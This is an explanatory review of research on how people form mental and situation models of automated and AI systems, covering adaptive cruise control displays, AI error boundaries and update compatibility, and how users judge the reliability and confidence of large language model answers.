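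The committee behind the report thinks that people who have to act quickly will rely mostly on the live display, and that explanations will mainly improve their mental models, which helps them the next time. For example, a dashboard symbol could show the driver that the sensor hasn't detected the motorcycle, and a message after the drive could explain why, so that she doesn't wrongly blame the rain. If a person has time to read an explanation before deciding, the committee expects both the display and the explanation to affect the decision.

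### Showing drivers the limits of ACC

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a live display in a driving simulator. They randomly assigned 24 drivers to drive with or without a small dashboard screen showing a yellow shape that changed with the traffic.

| Part of the display | What it showed |
| --- | --- |
| Position of the shape | The time gap to the car ahead (lower meant shorter) |
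| Height of the shape | How soon the cars would collide at their current speeds (taller meant sooner) |
| Width of the shape | The difference in speed |
| Triangle or trapezoid | A triangle if the driver was catching up or going at the same speed, a trapezoid if the car ahead was pulling away |
| Dashed lines | The limits of ACC's braking |
| Color | How well the sensor was working (the yellow faded to gray in heavy rain) |

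In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked about three times as hard as ACC could. Drivers without the display took longer to brake in the more severe failures. Drivers with it braked faster, and about equally fast however severe the failure was. They had no collisions, compared with five in the other group. The braking times are better evidence than the collisions, because if both groups were equally likely to crash, all five collisions would still fall in the same group one time in 16.

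The display made no reliable difference in rain, when the sensor sometimes failed. Drivers in both groups tended not to use ACC in the rain, so they had few failures to respond to.

Seppelt and Lee measured drivers' behavior, not their beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show which layer the display improved. The display also helped drivers keep a steadier gap when they drove without ACC, so some of its benefit in traffic may have come from seeing the gap more clearly rather than from understanding what ACC was doing.

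The first experiment compared the display with no display. In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) compared continuous information about the limits of adaptive cruise control (ACC) with warnings given only at particular moments. Across two experiments with 48 drivers, continuous information led people to rely on ACC more appropriately and to act early more often when it failed. A display that combined sound and pictures worked best.

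Continuous information also improved drivers' understanding of the system, so a live display can improve their mental models as well as their understanding in the moment. A driver who often sees the shape reach the dashed lines when the car ahead brakes hard can learn how much ACC can handle, and may remember this in a car without the display.

### Reasons that arrive before the decision

Explanations can also help with the decision at hand. In a 2016 experiment that the National Academies describe, Mercado and colleagues varied how much information people saw about a software agent's recommendations. When the display added the agent's reasoning, people correctly followed its recommendations 11 percent more often and correctly rejected them 12 percent more often. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct rejections by a further 14 percent but correct acceptances by only 2 percent,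 so it seems to have helped mostly by making people notice bad advice.

The committee's division between displays and explanations is therefore a useful guide to when people can absorb information, but it doesn't determine whether the information will affect their mental model or their situation model. Researchers also disagree about timing. Endsley argues that live displays will matter more as AI systems learn and people's mental models go out of date. Miller argued in 2021 that people in demanding military situations will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works, so they need information beforehand in training and briefings, or afterward in a review.

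The committee cites studies in which explanations risked making people rely too much on a system, even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. A driver might trust ACC more because it displays explanations, without learning anything about when it will fail.

### Learning where an AI system makes mistakes

The displays showed the limits of an ACC system that did not change during the experiment. The committee expects people to have more trouble keeping an accurate mental model of a system that learns, because its abilities and decisions can change. People may also struggle to learn its limits in the first place.

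Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn an AI system's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which a simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to label an object as defective. Players who accepted a recommendation won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The correct labels were random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

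Players got better at this with practice when Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule. One player, whose Marvin always failed on small circles, first learned to distrust the small red ones and then the small blue ones. She worked out only later that the color didn't matter. Players earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles". They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

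Random mistakes made learning much harder. In one version, Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of the objects that fit the rule and 15 percent of those that didn't, and the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

The payoffs may partly explain this result. Even if a player knew the rule perfectly, accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside it would earn her an average of only

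0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent,

compared with 4 cents when the rule had no exceptions. She had less to gain from learning the rule, as well as more trouble finding it. Bansal and colleagues also left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam, which may make learning look easier than it was for the whole group.

### When a better system makes the team worse

A player who has learned the rule can still lose that advantage after an update. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), players judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. For some players, the update was *compatible*, meaning it introduced no new mistakes. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. For other players, Marvin started making mistakes on objects it used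 to get right.

Players and Marvin did better together after compatible updates. After incompatible updates, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new error boundary.

A calculation with the game's payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose a player sees 100 objects and knows exactly which 20 the old Marvin gets wrong. She accepts its advice on the other 80 and earns 320 cents. The new Marvin gets only 15 wrong. Suppose the update is incompatible, and all 15 errors fall among the 80 objects on which she accepts its advice.

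| | Marvin's accuracy | Earnings if she keeps her old mental model | Earnings once she has learned the new boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 80% | 320 cents | |
| After a compatible update | 85% | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| After an incompatible update | 85% | 20 cents | 340 cents |

With her old mental model, the player gets 65 objects right and 15 wrong, so she wins 260 cents and loses 240. She remembers perfectly what she learned, but it is no longer true. The loss is temporary if she has time to learn the new boundary, but if updates come faster than she can learn, she may never catch up.

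Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. The incompatible update in the example scores 65/80, or 0.81, so even an update with a fairly high score can cause large losses if the penalty for a mistake is much larger than the reward for a success.

They also tested ordinary machine-learning programs on real data, training one version on 200 cases and a second on 5,000. For one type of program that predicted whether hospital patients would die, the second version was better overall but had a compatibility score of only 0.40. Most updates probably involve a smaller change than this, so the result doesn't show how often real updates would disrupt people's mental models.

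Developers can discourage new mistakes during training. A program normally learns by reducing its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Bansal and colleagues proposed reducing

total loss = *L* + *λ* · *D*,

where *L* is the ordinary loss and *D* is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. A larger *λ* gives compatibility more weight. In their tests, they could increase compatibility somewhat without giving up much accuracy, but high compatibility could cost more.

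Developers who can't prevent an update from introducing new mistakes could at least tell users what has changed. Remote updates can reach operators with little notice, and the National Academies call for research on how to explain changes quickly, perhaps by comparing them with what the person already knows. For adaptive cruise control, "The car now brakes for motorcycles but may miss low trailers" would be more useful than "Performance improved by 5 percent", because the driver can tell which belief to change.

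Some information that used to be stable may move from the mental model to the situation model. The National Academies give the example of a team in which people and AI systems keep exchanging tasks. Who does what was once part of a fairly lasting mental model, but members of such a team have to keep track of it from moment to moment. A mental model of the team would still help, for instance because someone who has one would know to check who is currently in charge.

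More recent work addresses these questions for other AI systems. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) covers systems that generate text or other content, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) is about people's beliefs when an AI system has several tasks. But *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

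### From one answer to the next

Marvin had one task, but a *large language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can answer questions about almost anything. Users can't test it on every question, so they have to guess how well it will answer new ones from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this guess, which they call the *human generalization function*.

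In their survey, participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. These judgments mainly concern the stored mental model, because people used one result to form a more general idea of what the system could do.

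People didn't change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers looked for pairs that would change them and trained a small language model called BERT to predict when this would happen. The model predicted that people would revise their estimates after 46 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones. The effect also seemed to depend on the question. For example, a correct answer to an easy question about color did little to convince people that the system could do difficult chemistry, but a wrong answer made them doubt it.

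Generalizing like this can go wrong when a system's abilities are uneven. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, correctly tracked the positions of three soccer players who kept swapping places, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. Someone who had seen the first answer would reasonably have expected the second to be right too.

Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable system can do worse in use. In their example, one system can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. If users of the second system conclude that it can do all mathematics, they will also give it single-variable calculus problems, and its average accuracy on the questions they choose may be lower than the first system's.

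To see whether this happens with real systems, the researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama-2. They scored how well people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, matched each model's answers:

score = *y* · *b* + *α* · (1 − *y*) · (1 − *b*).

Here *b* is the person's belief that the answer will be right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They then averaged the scores and put them on a scale from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. When *α* was 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99 percent sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379.

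The second result is weaker than it sounds. The best model, Alpaca, scored only 0.392, and the comparison used a sample of 500 pairs of questions. With *α* at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how skeptical people were about questions the model got wrong. Judging by all eight scores, people still gave those answers roughly a 60 percent chance of being right. So people were too optimistic about every model, and perhaps slightly more so about GPT-4.

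These models are now old, so the scores don't show how well current ones match people's expectations. The survey participants also judged a hypothetical model after seeing one answer, while a regular user might have seen thousands. But more experience would help only if there were a pattern to learn. A good simplification, in Moray's sense, lets a person ignore most details and still predict correctly. If a system solves one soccer puzzle but fails on a nearly identical one, a user may not find any short rule that does this. She may have to settle for knowing that the system sometimes fails on questions that look easy, and check each important answer.

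### How sure users are of an answer

Checking every answer takes time, so users need some sign of which ones are likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from the answers themselves. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, according to the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025).

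In the two main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. These estimates concern the momentary layer, because each was about one answer to one question. The researchers compared them with the language model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Ordinary users don't see these probabilities.

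People were generally overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. Their confidence was also much worse than the language model's own confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Language model | Its own confidence | People who read its explanations |
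| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure", as they should be. But longer explanations also made them more confident, without helping them spot wrong answers. An explanation can therefore change how a person understands the current situation without making that understanding more accurate.

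Some of the overconfidence may have come from participants' mental models of the systems. The researchers chose questions on which the language models' confidence ranged from low to high, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55 and 50 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. A participant who couldn't judge an answer might have relied on a default assumption, such as "These systems are usually right", which could be reasonable for ordinary questions but too optimistic for these. To find out, the researchers would have needed to know how accurate participants thought each system was before they read its answers.

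Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant that expresses doubt when its confidence is low, by keeping only the responses in which the explanation's wording matched the language model's confidence. With these explanations, people's confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, though. They could recognize that an answer was doubtful, but most didn't know enough about the subject to find a better one.

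This method needs a language model whose confidence is informative, and research suggests that developers can't assume this. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that the confidence of the commercial models they tested exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence in their answers to 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. But some models did well, including Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

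*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that language models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answers were presented as the user's but as high as 60 percent when they were presented as the model's own. This is a problem for an assistant that shows its confidence to users, because they most need a warning when its own answer is wrong.

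These three studies measured the confidence of language models, not what users believe about the models. *ConfidenceBench* acknowledges that a model's stated confidence may depend on how a researcher asks for it, so a model that is poorly calibrated in such a test may still have better internal information. Steyvers and colleagues used this kind of internal information.

### Measuring both layers for an AI system

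None of these experiments on AI systems measured both layers separately. Bansal and colleagues inferred players' mental models from their choices, Vafa and colleagues asked people to generalize from one answer to another question, and Steyvers and colleagues asked people about particular answers. The results are consistent with the two-layer account, but they don't show how a user's stored beliefs affect her judgment of the next answer.

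Researchers could test this by updating an assistant halfway through an experiment. They would first ask people which kinds of question the assistant answers well, then let them use it and ask how likely particular answers are to be right. The update would make the assistant worse at one subject, such as tax law, and better at another, and half the users would get a note saying so. If the note corrects their mental models, those users should become more doubtful about the tax answers and more confident about the answers in the other subject. If it only makes them cautious, they should doubt all the answers more.

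The researchers would have good methods, including freeze probes, for measuring what people understand in the moment. Measuring their stored mental models would be harder. The National Academies consider shared mental models, which members of a team have in common, quite difficult to measure objectively, and *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* found it unclear how researchers should quantify them in teams that include AI. Researchers who study ACC can at least compare a driver's beliefs with a fairly short list of what the system can and can't do. Researchers who study an AI assistant with uneven abilities would first have to make such a list by testing the assistant on many kinds of question, and then test it again after every update.
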